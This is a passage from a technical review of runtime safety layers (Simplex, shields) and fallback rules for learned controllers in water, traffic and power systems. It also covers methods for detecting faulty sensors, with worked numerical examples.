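Simplex takes all control away from the learned controller near the edge of the recoverable set, even if the controller's next command would have been harmless. An alternative is to check each command individually, using a component called a shield. The learned controller proposes a command, a fast simulation predicts the result, and the system carries out the command only if the predicted result is within limits. Otherwise, the system substitutes a safer command.

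Suppose the level in the wet well is 3.60 m and the pumps are already running. A monitor with a fixed switching level of 3.45 m would have switched to the simpler controller. A shield could let the learned controller keep choosing pump speeds and block only the commands that slow the pumps too much.

The shield has to simulate far enough ahead. Suppose the level is 3.80 m, the pumps are off and the shield simulates only the next minute. It predicts 3.85 m and lets the pumps stay off. But in the worst storm the water can rise 0.25 m before the pumps start, so overflow is already unavoidable. A sound shield must check that the predicted state is recoverable as well as admissible, so it needs much the same analysis as Simplex.

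In *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*, Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2026) simulate a microgrid that supplies a village from a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel-powered generators. A generator that has just stopped needs up to 8 minutes to cool down and warm up again before it can deliver normal power. The shield therefore simulates the next 9 minutes before it accepts a command to start or stop a generator. It assumes that demand rises and wind power falls at the fastest rates on record, while the battery discharges as fast as it can. If the simulation shows a shortage, the shield substitutes the closest command that avoids one. A second simulation, with steady wind and demand, checks that the plant would not have to use its emergency reserves.

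One shield for every rule in the plant would be difficult to design and check, so Nekoei and colleagues divided the work among small units in a hierarchy. Each unit has a simulation of its own equipment and enforces a few rules:

- The battery's unit keeps the charge within limits.
- Each generator's unit enforces warm-up, cool-down and a minimum run of 30 minutes.
- A unit above the generators makes them start and stop in a fixed order, so that the existing control system can take over if necessary.
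- The top unit matches supply to demand and runs the 9-minute check.

The learned controller used 24% less fuel than a rule already in industrial use, with similar battery wear. It broke no constraints in 100 simulated days based on real wind and demand data. Random commands passed through the same shields performed poorly, so the savings came from the learned controller, not the shields. A version trained with penalties for shortages also avoided them, but it burned more fuel because it was more cautious.

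### Shields on simulated transmission grids

Two other studies from 2026 used much shorter look-aheads on larger grids. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield that simulates one step ahead and replaces any command that would load a line beyond a set limit with "do nothing". A loading of 1.00 is a line's thermal limit. The hierarchical version has a learned upper layer that selects broad actions, such as disconnecting a line, and a lower layer that checks them. Malik disconnected a line in a small simulated grid and measured how long each controller kept the grid running, up to 200 steps.

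| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Commands blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, without a shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned, with a shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical, with a shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival for the ordinary learned controller, but average peak loading still exceeded the limit. Replacing bad commands with "do nothing" cannot relieve a line that the outage itself has overloaded, because that takes a corrective command. The hierarchical controller did much better, but the shield blocked only one command in every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the controller. The outage results do not include a hierarchical controller without a shield, so they cannot confirm this.

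On a larger grid that the controllers had not been trained on, the full system's advantage almost disappeared. The ordinary learned controller survived all 200 steps without a shield, with a peak loading of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full system.

In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) used a shield that reverts to a working controller. The study concerns automatic generation control, the standard system that adjusts generators to maintain a grid's frequency and its power exchanges with neighbouring areas. The learned controller is a decision transformer, a neural network that predicts the next command from recent states and commands. Shamseldein trained it on 12 hours of simulated operation under standard control.

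Each proposal must pass two checks. The first estimates the new flow on every line and takes about 2 milliseconds. The second simulates the grid's frequency for the next second and rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall too low or change too fast. If the proposal fails either check, the system uses the standard controller's command for that step. The whole cycle takes about 10 milliseconds.

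In tests on a model of the grid in the north-eastern United States and neighbouring Canada, the standard controller took over 0.78% of the time. The learned controller cut accumulated control error by more than 99%, but there was little to improve, because the error under standard control was already close to zero and the simulator kept supply and demand in balance for every controller.

The more useful result came from changing the grid's inertia, the tendency of its heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. Shamseldein trained the controller for a grid with reduced inertia. At or near the original inertia, the checks rejected 99.9% of its proposals. The frequency stayed within limits, but standard control was running the grid almost by itself. A monitor should therefore count rejected proposals, because a sudden increase is a sign that conditions no longer match the training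 data.

Both checks also miss some problems. For example, the frequency simulation treats the whole grid as one large generator, so it cannot detect regions swinging against each other.

### Choosing between the two designs

| | Simplex | Checking each command |
|---|---|---|
| Computing load | Low in operation, because engineers do most of the analysis beforehand | Higher, with a simulation or optimisation at every step |
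| Chattering | The plant can switch back and forth between controllers | Commands can alternate between the proposed and substituted values |
| Caution | The learned controller loses all control near the edge of the recoverable set | The learned controller keeps control, but worst-case forecasts can block harmless commands |
| Dependence on a plant model | An outdated model puts the switching level in the wrong place | An outdated model makes every prediction less reliable |

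Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, prefer Simplex for small computers with tight deadlines, because a shield that solves an optimisation problem at every step may not finish in time. Their example is a mobile robot that needs a new command every 50 milliseconds. Nekoei and colleagues' shield takes less than 50 milliseconds of a one-minute step, so computing load should seldom determine the choice between Simplex and a shield in water systems or at junctions.

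Chattering, or rapid switching back and forth, deserves more attention in these systems because it wears out equipment. A pump that starts and stops every minute may soon overheat. Simplex can also chatter, as it did in Wheatman and colleagues' traffic test. The system reverted to the fallback, traffic recovered, the learned controller returned, and traffic slowed again. They required the fallback to stay in control for at least 60 seconds, and they set the traffic speed for returning to the learned controller higher than the speed for reverting to the fallback.

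Some designers avoid abrupt switches by blending the two controllers' commands:

u = (1 − σ) u₁ + σ u₂

Here u₁ is the learned controller's command, u₂ is the fallback's, and the weight σ rises from 0 to 1 as the plant approaches a limit. Blending the commands gives smoother changes, but as Jäger and colleagues note, the two commands may cancel each other out, and the blend is hard to prove safe. Blending also makes no sense for some equipment, such as a traffic signal, which can't give 60% of a green to one road and 40% to the road that crosses it.

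A designer can combine the two main designs. The shield replaces occasional bad commands, and the monitor switches fully to the simpler controller if the shield intervenes too often or the plant nears the edge of the recoverable set.

### Recoverable sets that change with conditions

A fixed switching level has to allow for the worst storm, even on a dry day. If the wet well can rise by only 0.01 m a minute in dry weather, the same formula gives a switching level of 3.81 m, and the learned controller can use another 36 cm of the well's depth. The monitor can use that level only if no storm could raise the inflow during the 9-minute response.

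Jäger and colleagues automated this kind of adjustment for their robot, which had to stay within 1 m of a path. Before operation, they computed a separate recoverable set for each range of path curvature. During operation, the monitor finds which ranges the robot could meet before it has recovered, and takes the states that all of their sets have in common:

R(now) = the intersection of Rₖ over every range k that may occur

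This set is at least as large as one that must cover every possible curvature. The slow calculations, done in advance, took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each fallback controller. In operation, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide, and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

The robot also had two fallback controllers. The slower one could recover from more positions, while the faster one got back to the path sooner. The monitor let the learned controller continue as long as either fallback could recover from the predicted state. During recovery, the monitor could switch fallbacks if that would get the robot back to the path sooner.

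In simulations that used the same equations as the design, predicting one step ahead kept the robot within the limit in every run. With the same prediction, the real robot strayed by as much as 11 m because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip. With a half-second prediction, each fallback worked by itself, but the robot broke the limit three times when it could use both, each time when the system switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. Only a prediction of 0.75 seconds kept the robot within the limit in every configuration. Each additional fallback therefore adds switches between controllers that engineers have to test, and a margin that works in simulation may be far too small for real equipment.

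*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) reduces the design work by deriving the switching rule automatically from a barrier certificate. This is a mathematical function that proves the plant cannot cross from safe states into unsafe ones under the fallback controller. The resulting rule takes little computation to evaluate. In tests on a microgrid with a neural network controller, the method kept the microgrid safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network.

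*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces unnecessary reversions by letting the learned component issue a second command. If its first command breaks a limit, the safety layer sends back the limit and requests another. The fallback acts only if the second command also fails. A pumping station that makes one decision a minute has plenty of time for this exchange, since Bansal and colleagues designed it for self-driving vehicles, which have very little time to spare.

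### When the shield reads a faulty sensor

A shield with a faulty sensor will let bad commands through. Suppose the wet well's sensor sticks at 3.00 m while the true level is 3.70 m, and the learned controller proposes leaving the pumps off for five minutes. The shield predicts a level of 3.25 m and allows the command, but the water reaches 3.95 m, by which point it is too late for the pumps to prevent an overflow. The next check starts from 3.00 m again. A better simulation would not help, because it would start from the same wrong level.

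The 2026 grid studies do not show how often this would happen. Malik's shield used the simulator's own model and complete data, Nekoei and colleagues assumed exact sensor readings, and Shamseldein left corrupted data for future work.

Part of the problem is manageable if the error has a known limit. The 0.10 m allowance in the wet well example covers small errors, and a similar calculation covers missing readings. If the last trusted reading was 3.00 m, the true level was at most 3.10 m. Rising at 0.05 m a minute, it could reach 3.75 m, the edge of the recoverable set, after 13 minutes. The station must order the pumps to start before then, even if no new reading arrives.

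This works only if the monitor can detect that readings are missing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that designers write down the sensor quality each component assumes, and that components report an "unknown" or "degraded" status when the assumption fails. A shield that receives such a status should stop approving commands and switch the system to a controller that doesn't need the missing data.

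A stuck sensor may give no warning, so the safety layer needs a second, independent source of information. Bansal and colleagues warn that faults can spread when a safety layer uses the learned layer's outputs. If a learned model fills in a missing water level and the safety layer uses the same estimate, one error can both produce a bad command and lead the safety layer to approve it.

A float switch at 3.70 m in the wet well provides that separation because it is wired directly to the pump starter. It would start the pumps even if the level sensor still read 3.00 m and the shield had approved every command. In the worst storm, the water would rise to 3.95 m, just short of overflowing, before the pumps reached full speed.

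## Choosing the fixed rules to fall back to

The float switch in the wet well is a good last resort because it works without the level sensor. Every fallback controller needs that kind of independence from the failed component, but it also has to cope with the plant as it finds it. Four tests cover the main requirements:

- The fallback does not need the failed input.
- It can start from the state in which the learned controller leaves the plant.
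- Its settings suit present conditions.
- It can run for as long as the repair takes.

The designer should apply the tests to each row of the degraded-mode table, because a controller that passes them for one failure may not pass for another.

Some dependencies are easy to miss. A pump rule that seems local may read its tank level through a server at the control centre, so it would stop working if the link to that server failed.

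The starting state matters most when the learned controller runs the plant closer to its limits than the old rules did. If there is a hard safety limit, the plant must still be in the recoverable set. At a junction, the practical concern is recovery time. Suppose the learned controller leaves a queue of 30 cars on one road, and the fixed plan clears 12 cars in each 90-second cycle while 10 more arrive. The queue shrinks by two cars a cycle and takes over 22 minutes to clear. A temporary plan with a longer green for that road would clear it sooner.

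Small errors also add up during a long repair. In dry weather, the stormwater station described earlier receives 72 m³ of water an hour. If its timer runs the pumps only long enough to remove 69 m³ each hour, the tank's 150 m³ of free space fills in 50 hours. That is enough time for an overnight repair, but not if a replacement sensor takes a week to arrive.

### Traffic signals

A city typically has separate time-of-day plans for the morning peak, evening peak and night, so each signal's clock must be right. Clocks at neighbouring junctions on a coordinated road must also agree, because a 15-second error can make cars arrive at a red light instead of a green one. *Resilient Cooperative Control of Connected and Automated Mixed Traffic*, a 2026 review, describes fixed timing as predictable and easy to implement but unable to react quickly to sudden changes in demand.

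Vehicle-actuated control can run without the control centre but still needs the junction's own detectors. When a detector fails, the local controller usually places a constant call, which means it assumes a vehicle is always waiting. Assuming that no vehicle is waiting could leave drivers at a red light indefinitely. With a constant call, the road gets a green in every cycle, often up to the maximum length. If a side road needs 10 seconds of green but gets its maximum of 40, the junction wastes 30 seconds per cycle. A shorter maximum that applies only during detector faults reduces this waste.

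Constant calls can also mislead other software. FHWA's sample requirements for adaptive systems include detecting greens that repeatedly fail to clear the queue, with repeated maximum-length greens as suggested evidence. A failed detector on constant call produces the same pattern on an empty road, so the software should ignore this evidence on that detector's approach until someone repairs the detector.

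MaxPressure is a newer rule that researchers often use as a benchmark for learned controllers. It gives green to the phase with the greatest imbalance between the traffic waiting to enter the junction and the traffic on the roads beyond it:

pressure of a phase = Σ (x_in − x_out)

The sum covers every movement in the phase, x_in is the number of vehicles on the incoming lane, and x_out is the number on the outgoing lane. Subtracting x_out stops the signal from sending cars into a road that is already full. The rule is an attractive fallback because it is short enough to check by hand and has mathematical guarantees about the traffic it can handle, but it depends entirely on accurate vehicle counts.

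### MaxPressure with failed sensors

*Beyond static snapshots* (Singh, Subitha and Kavitha, 2026) measured how much this dependence matters by simulating 21 junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, and removing the local readings at randomly chosen junctions. The table shows average travel times for MaxPressure and three learned methods. MPLight learns from the same pressure values that MaxPressure uses. CoLight also uses information from neighbouring junctions, and HC-STGRL, which the paper proposes, adds a memory of recent traffic.

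| Controller | No failures | 10% failed | 15% failed | 20% failed | Increase at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | 218 s | 278 s | 313 s | 355 s | 62.4% |
| MPLight | 189 s | 223 s | 249 s | 278 s | 47.0% |
| CoLight | 179 s | 208 s | 232 s | 258 s | 44.7% |
| HC-STGRL | 158 s | 171 s | 182 s | 199 s | 25.4% |

The simple rule suffered most because, as Singh and colleagues explain, the pressure calculation becomes meaningless without local queue counts. In the earlier junction, 14 cars are waiting on the northern approach and six on the eastern one. If the roads beyond them hold three cars and one respectively, the pressures are 11 and 5, so the north gets green. If the northern detector reports zero, the north's pressure drops to −3, which is below the east's even after the eastern queue has cleared and its pressure has fallen to −1.

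CoLight and HC-STGRL can also use information from neighbouring junctions. When cars cannot leave a junction whose sensors have failed, queues form on the roads around it, and sensors at neighbouring junctions can detect them. HC-STGRL learns to give more weight to data from those neighbours. MPLight's smaller loss is harder to explain because it also relies on pressure. Singh and colleagues attribute it to MPLight's learned rule, but they did not isolate the cause.

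Fixed timing, which uses no detectors, averaged 288 seconds on the same network. MaxPressure became slower than the fixed plan between 10% and 15% sensor failure, and was 23% slower at 20% failure. All three learned methods were still faster than the fixed plan at 20%. A city that switched from CoLight to MaxPressure because 20% of its sensors had failed would have added more than a minute and a half to the average trip.

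MaxPressure is a better fallback when the detectors work but the learned model is out of date. When detectors fail, a time-of-day plan or actuated control with constant calls is safer. Singh and colleagues recommend fixed timing or MaxPressure when communication links fail. MaxPressure works in that case only if each junction can still count the cars on its outgoing roads, which may require data from the next junction's detectors.

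The exact crossover will differ in other cities. The failures in this study were random and independent, and Singh and colleagues expect their method to lose its advantage faster if a power cut disables a whole block of junctions. The fixed plan was also calculated for the simulated traffic, and many real plans fit their traffic less well.

The delay caused by a fixed plan also depends on the time of day. In the main test, the average trip took 129 seconds longer under the fixed plan than under HC-STGRL. With demand at 65% of its peak, the difference was 64 seconds, and at 25% it was 26 seconds. A city can therefore revert to a fixed plan more readily at night than in the rush hour.

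### Power networks

Many power devices already have a local rule that works without the control centre. Solar and battery inverters, which convert direct current to the grid's alternating current, can follow a volt-var curve. The inverter measures the voltage at its terminals and uses the curve to set its reactive power, the part of the power flow that oscillates between equipment and the grid and delivers no net energy. It absorbs reactive power to lower the local voltage and supplies it to raise the voltage.

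The US interconnection standard IEEE 1547-2018 includes a default curve for inverters in areas with a lot of solar power. Within 2% of the nominal voltage, the inverter does nothing. Between 2% and 8% above it, the inverter absorbs

Q = 0.44 S (V − 1.02) / 0.06

S is the inverter's rating and V is the voltage as a fraction of nominal. At V = 1.05, the inverter absorbs 22% of its rating. The curve is symmetrical, so at V = 0.95 the inverter supplies the same amount. The rule needs one voltage reading and no messages, but it doesn't account for overloaded lines elsewhere. A steep curve can also make neighbouring inverters react to each other and oscillate.

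A second local rule limits how much power solar panels and batteries may export. In some areas, the network company sends these limits regularly and raises them when the lines have room. If the messages stop, the device should switch to a lower, stored limit when the last one it received expires. Suppose 200 homes share a line that can always accept 400 kW of exports, and on a favourable day the company allows 10 kW per home. If communications fail and every home keeps that limit, exports could reach 2,000 kW after the line no longer has room for them. A default of 2 kW per home keeps the total within 400 kW even if all 200 connections fail. The default for batteries should also limit charging, because 200 batteries charging together during the evening peak can overload the same line.

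For the balance between generation and demand, the natural fallback is the automatic generation control that grid operators already use. Every few seconds it calculates the area control error, the amount by which a region is out of balance:

ACE = (P − P₀) + B (f − f₀)

The error is (P − P₀) + B(f − f₀), where P is the region's net exports, P₀ is their scheduled value, f is the grid frequency, f₀ is its target, and B converts a frequency error into megawatts. If exports are 50 MW too low, the frequency is 0.04 Hz too low and B is 500 MW per Hz, the error is −70 MW, and the control raises generation by 70 MW. The control needs a frequency measurement, a meter on every line to neighbouring regions and a link to the generators. If one of those meters sticks, the control will correct an imbalance that does not exist.

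Generators have a simpler rule below that one. A governor at each machine raises output when the frequency falls, using only a local measurement. With a typical setting of 5%, a drop of 0.1 Hz on a 50 Hz grid raises output by 4% of the machine's rating. Governors stop the frequency from falling further, but they do not fully restore it or the scheduled exports, so operators must eventually do both by hand.

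A conservative optimisation needs far more data. It calculates the cheapest generator settings from a physical model of the grid, with extra margins such as keeping every line below 85% of its limit. It can replace a learned controller whose model no longer fits, but helps little when measurements are missing.

| Fallback | Measurements it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Volt-var curve | Voltage at the device | Ignores conditions elsewhere on the grid |
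| Default export and charging limits | Power at the customer's connection, and a clock | Wastes solar power when the lines have room |
| Automatic generation control | Frequency and flows to neighbouring regions | A faulty meter causes a wrong correction |
| Generator governors | Frequency at the machine | Leave a remaining error |
| Conservative optimisation | Voltages, flows, breaker positions and forecasts for the whole grid | Cannot run reliably on incomplete data |

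### Pumps, gates and aeration

In the usual local rule, a pump starts at an upper water level and stops at a lower one. The distance between them determines how often the pump starts. If V is the volume between the two levels and Q is the pump's capacity, the shortest possible time between starts is

T = 4V / Q

This worst case occurs when the inflow is half the pump's capacity. A pump that removes 0.1 m³ a second, with 15 m³ between its start and stop levels, starts at most six times an hour. If the manufacturer allows only four starts an hour, the designer has to move the levels further apart.

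A rule that starts pumps at a set water level is dependable but reacts late. In Tian and colleagues' 2026 simulations, pumps under this rule started only after rain had begun to fill the tanks. Their language-model controller reverts to the level rules when its commands fail a check, so it could lose most of its benefit if it stayed on those rules throughout a storm. Operators could recover some of that benefit without a learned model by lowering the start levels when the weather service issues a warning, so that the pumps empty the tanks before the rain.

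A sewer gate can follow a similar rule, but its sensor should be close by. Leitão and colleagues simulated a chain of five tanks in which a standard feedback controller moved a gate to hold the water level steady in the last tank. As they moved the gate further upstream from the sensor, the water took longer to respond, so the controller overcorrected and the level swung above and below its target. The water behind the gate also rose higher, which moved some of the flood risk upstream. In a separate test, noise in the readings had almost no effect on a simpler controller that looks up the gate position in a table, so delay may be a bigger problem than noise for a local gate.

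Local control is also relatively cheap. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a target price of under €100,000 for the CENTAUR gate, compared with more than €1 million for a small centralised system.

Aeration usually has two control loops. One sets a target for dissolved oxygen based on the ammonium level, and the other adjusts the blowers to reach that target. If the ammonium sensor fails, the second loop can hold a fixed oxygen target, such as 2 mg/L, as long as the oxygen probe still works. If the probe fails too, the plant can run the blowers on a timetable based on past loads.

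The local controller should switch to a fixed oxygen target that covers the heaviest load likely during the repair, rather than keep the last target. A target of 0.8 mg/L may suit the light load at three in the morning but leave too little oxygen when the morning peak arrives. An excessive target wastes electricity and can also hinder nitrate removal, because the bacteria that remove nitrate need zones with almost no oxygen.

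The simplest fallback in a drainage system is a passive overflow, usually a weir, which is a fixed wall that water spills over. The flow over a weir is roughly

Q = 1.7 L h^1.5

L is the weir's length in metres and h is the height of the water above its crest. A 3 m weir could carry the stormwater station's whole storm inflow of 0.25 m³ a second with water only 13 cm above the crest. The weir can still fail if debris blocks it or a high river backs up behind it. The spilled water may also pollute the river, so an overflow limits the damage from a failure but does not replace the pumps.

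### Drainage control when communications fail

A central controller can hold water in one part of a city while it drains another, but it needs working links to every site. Dantzer and Kerkez (2025) point out in *Teamwork without talking* that severe storms often cause flooding and communications failures together. The controller is therefore most likely to lose its links when coordination matters most.

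A decentralised system avoids this dependence because each station acts on its own readings. The drawback is poorer coordination. One station may empty its tank into a sewer that another station is already filling. Zhang, Tian and Liao (2023), in *Towards coordinated and robust real-time control*, address this by training controllers together and then letting them act separately. Their code includes a standard method that breaks the value of a joint decision into a sum:

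Q_total = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(oₙ, aₙ)

Here o is what a station observes and a is the action it takes. During training, the total reflects flooding across the whole network, so each station learns to account for how its actions affect the others. In operation, each station chooses the action that maximises its own term, which requires no messages. Zhang and colleagues applied their approach to two simulated networks, one with six storage tanks and four adjustable outlets and the other with two pumping stations. This kind of decentralised learned controller can keep working when a communication link is lost, but it still needs a fixed rule to fall back to in case the learned models become unreliable.

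Dantzer and Kerkez kept the central strategy but gave every site an approximate model of the whole system. The small computer at each valve uses this model and its local measurements to estimate the water depths in the other basins, then acts as the central controller probably would. In their case study, the result stayed close to centralised control even when the sites reported only once every seven days on average.

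That easily covers most repairs, and it needs no input from the failed link. The weak point is the model. If a valve across town jams, the other sites will keep acting as if it had moved, and a utility that enlarges a basin has to update every site's copy of the model. A site should therefore switch to a simple rule based on water level if its own level differs too much from the model's prediction.

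Tian, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Combined Sewer Overflow and Flooding Mitigation Through a Reliable Real-Time Control*, addressed a different risk, that a single learned controller will decide erratically. They trained five controllers with different reinforcement-learning methods and combined them in a system called Voting. An independent drainage model forecasts the results of each controller's strategy, and model predictive control, a conventional method, uses the forecasts to choose among the strategies. In simulations of a drainage system in eastern China, Voting's choices were more reliable than those of any single controller.

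The preprint, *Combined Sewer Overflow and flooding Reduction through a Safe Real-Time Control*, described this as a guarantee of safety, while the published version calls it only "relatively reliable". The second description is more accurate. Voting helps when one controller makes a mistake that the others do not, but a stuck level sensor could mislead all five controllers and the drainage model. The station therefore still needs a fallback for bad data.

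Conventional model predictive control can also require too many sensors and too much computing time to serve as a fallback. The version in Tian and colleagues' 2026 study cut spills by 79% to 95% compared with the level rules, but the researchers assumed it had readings from every point in the network and set no limit on its computing time. Each step took more than 1,000 seconds, although the system needed a new command every 600 seconds. A practical version would have to run under a time limit and with far fewer sensors.

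### Fallbacks that have gone stale

A fixed rule can become outdated just as a learned one can. Singh and colleagues set their fixed plans with Webster's equation, a standard formula for the best length of a signal cycle:

C = (1.5 L + 5) / (1 − Y)

L is the time lost in each cycle while the lights change, and Y is demand as a share of what the roads could carry with a continuous green. Suppose L is 10 seconds and Y was 0.60 when engineers set the plan. The formula gives a cycle of 50 seconds, with usable green for 40 seconds, or 80% of the time. If traffic has since grown by 40%, Y is now 0.84, so demand exceeds the available green and the queues grow in every cycle. For today's traffic, the formula gives a cycle of 125 seconds.

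A learned controller can hide this problem. While it runs the junction well, nobody sees the old plan in use, and the city has less reason to pay for retiming. A better controller may therefore leave the plan unchecked for longer. By contrast, the French treatment plants used their fallback thresholds so often that staff had regular chances to notice a bad one.

Fixed rules in water systems can also become outdated. Pump start levels may have been set before a new housing estate connected to the sewer, and a fixed oxygen target before a factory opened. Fallbacks that contain a model need even more maintenance, because engineers have to recalibrate the model as the sewer changes.

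A utility can check whether the fallback's settings are out of date by simulating it on recent data, at least once a year and after any major change to the plant. It can also run the fallback on the real system for a few hours each month, under supervision and in mild conditions. A city could run these live tests during the scheduled non-adaptive periods in FHWA's sample requirements. It would still need the simulation, because a test on a quiet Sunday doesn't show how the plan performs in the weekday rush.

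### When no safe stop exists

Some systems have no safe state in which to wait for help. Sewage continues to arrive when the pumps stop, and the bacteria in a treatment plant need air within hours. A power grid has to balance supply and demand continuously. Its last automatic defence is a set of relays that cut power to some customers when the frequency falls too low, to protect the rest of the grid.

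Fallback rules are particularly difficult to choose for drinking water. If a disinfectant sensor fails, the plant can add a fixed amount of chlorine per cubic metre of water. This needs only a flow meter and a working dosing pump, but it will underdose if the incoming water suddenly becomes dirtier. If the pump fails as well, it is unsafe to let water keep flowing without chlorine.

Storage can make a temporary shutdown safe. If a town uses 500 m³ an hour and has 4,000 m³ of treated water in its reservoir, the plant can shut down for eight hours. The learned controller must therefore keep that much in reserve, even when drawing the reservoir down would save electricity. The same approach works if a sewer tank always has some free space or a battery always has some charge.

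If storage is impossible, the utility has to make the lowest mode more reliable, for example with a second dosing pump on a separate power supply. It may also have to restrict the learned controller to adjustments that cannot cause harm before a person arrives. For example, the controller could adjust the chlorine dose to within 5% of the fixed rule's value, so that losing the controller changes the dose only slightly.

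## Detecting faulty sensors

A fallback controller suits only some failures, so the monitor has to identify which input has failed. It has to do this quickly, because in the wet well example each extra minute of detection delay lowered the switching level by 5 cm. A sensor that stops reporting is easy to detect within seconds, but a probe that drifts by 0.01 mg a day can go unnoticed for weeks. Most monitors therefore run several tests in parallel, from simple limits on one reading to statistical comparisons across a network.

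### Checks on a single sensor

The cheapest checks need only the sensor's own readings and a few fixed limits. The limits below are illustrative.

| Check | Vehicle count, every 30 seconds | Grid voltage, every 2 seconds | Water level, every minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | More than 20 vehicles in one lane | Below zero, or above 130% of nominal | Below the floor of the well or above its rim |
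| Rate of change | Little use, because real counts jump when a group of cars arrives | A change of more than 20% between readings | A rise of more than 0.1 m, when the worst storm causes 0.05 m |
| Stuck value | Zero for 15 minutes in the morning peak | The same value to the last digit for a minute | The same value for 5 minutes while a pump runs |
| Time stamp | More than 1 minute old | More than 10 seconds old | More than 3 minutes old |

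Some limits catch physically impossible data. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) gives the example of a negative voltage magnitude, which grid software can delete before further analysis. A reading outside other limits only suggests a fault. A short circuit can halve a voltage from one reading to the next, so the monitor should check a neighbouring meter before it treats the sensor as faulty.

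The stuck-value check works because the last digit of a healthy sensor's reading normally flickers. It fails if the software rounds the readings or transmits them only when they change. The waiting time is a compromise, because a calm tank may hold the same level for several minutes, but a 10-minute wait would lower the wet well's switching level to 3.10 m.

A time stamp is useful only if the sensor applies it. If the control centre stamps each reading on arrival, a faulty radio that keeps resending an old value will appear to be working.

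An oxygen probe that always reads 0.5 mg/L too high passes all four checks. To find that kind of fault, the monitor needs something to compare the reading with.

### Comparing a reading with other evidence

The simplest comparison is with a duplicate sensor. If two level sensors disagree by more than their normal error, one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Until a technician checks them, the controller can use the more cautious reading, which in a wet well is the higher one.

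A third sensor makes it possible to outvote a faulty one, and taking the median of the readings works better than averaging them. Suppose the monitor should revert at 3.45 m, the true level is 3.70 m, and the sensors read 3.70 m, 3.68 m and, because one is stuck, 2.80 m. The average is 3.39 m, which is too low to make the monitor revert, but the median is 3.68 m, so a monitor that uses the median reverts as it should.

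Duplicates cost money, and many sites can get a comparison for free from a physical balance. Water that enters a tank has to leave it or raise the level, so over a time t the level should change by

Δh = (Q_in − Q_out) t / A

where A is the tank's surface area. If a 50 m² tank takes in 0.10 m³ a second and the pumps remove 0.08, the level should rise by 0.24 m in 10 minutes. The residual is the difference between a reading and the value predicted for it. If the sensor shows no rise at all, the residual is −0.24 m, far more than normal error. The cause could also be a bad flow meter, so a large residual shows that something is wrong without always showing what.

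A similar balance applies to cars and could reveal the failed northern detector in the earlier junction example. If a detector further up the same road has counted 14 cars in the past two minutes and none have crossed the stop line, those cars must be in the queue. Parked cars and side roads make traffic balances less exact than water balances, so the limits have to be looser.

A trained model can also supply the prediction. In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) placed one between the sensors and a reinforcement-learning controller for heating and cooling. A neural network predicts the current room temperature from past readings and control actions, and a second network chooses either the sensor reading or the prediction, depending on which looks more reliable. In simulations, this significantly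 reduced temperature violations under several kinds of sensor fault. However, the predictor uses past readings from the same sensor, so a slow drift could carry over into the prediction.

In drinking water systems, a faulty sensor can be hard to tell from a real emergency. Many contaminants react with chlorine, so a low chlorine reading can be a sign of contamination, but it can also come from the sensor itself, because chlorine sensors need frequent calibration. Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025), in *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift*, simulated two networks in which some sensors read 2% low and arsenite sometimes entered the pipes. Their method measures how far recent data have moved from a reference period. It treats a moderate change as sensor drift and retrains on the new data, and it treats a large change as possible contamination.

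Li and colleagues tried to locate the source of contamination in four scenarios, and their method narrowed it to between two and five points in the network. It produced 122 to 266 false positives and 7 to 34 false negatives per scenario. They chose the thresholds by experiment for each scenario, which a utility could not do for a contamination event it has never had. Weak or gradual contamination might also look like drift, in which case retraining would teach the model to treat it as normal.

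### Bad data in power-system state estimation

Grid control centres have the most developed version of these comparisons. State estimation takes measurements from across the network and finds the voltages that fit all of them best. The usual method, weighted least squares, chooses the state x that minimises

J(x) = Σ [ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ ]²

Here zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value the network equations predict for it, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of that meter's error. Dividing by σᵢ gives accurate meters more influence.

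The first test checks whether the best fit is good enough. If the only errors are normally distributed noise, J follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, where m is the number of measurements and n the number of unknowns. If the value of J would be very unlikely under that distribution, at least one measurement is probably bad.

To find the culprit, the software divides each residual by its own expected standard deviation:

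normalised residual = |rᵢ| / √Ωᵢᵢ

In *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022), the estimator flags the measurement with the largest normalised residual as suspect if that value exceeds 3. The residuals are normalised using their covariance matrix, Ω.

A real estimator solves for hundreds or thousands of unknowns, but this example has only one. Suppose four meters measure the voltage at the same 400 kV substation, and each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 kV. They read 400, 401, 399 and 408 kV. A range check would accept the last reading, which is only 2% above nominal. Because the meters are equally accurate, the least-squares estimate is the average of the readings, 402 kV.

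| Meter | Reading | Residual | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 kV | −2 | 2.3 |
| B | 401 kV | −1 | 1.2 |
| C | 399 kV | −3 | 3.5 |
| D | 408 kV | 6 | 6.9 |

J is 4 + 1 + 9 + 36 = 50. With three degrees of freedom, noise alone would push J above 7.81 only 5% of the time, so the data fail the test. Each Ωᵢᵢ is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, because every reading pulls the estimate a little towards itself.

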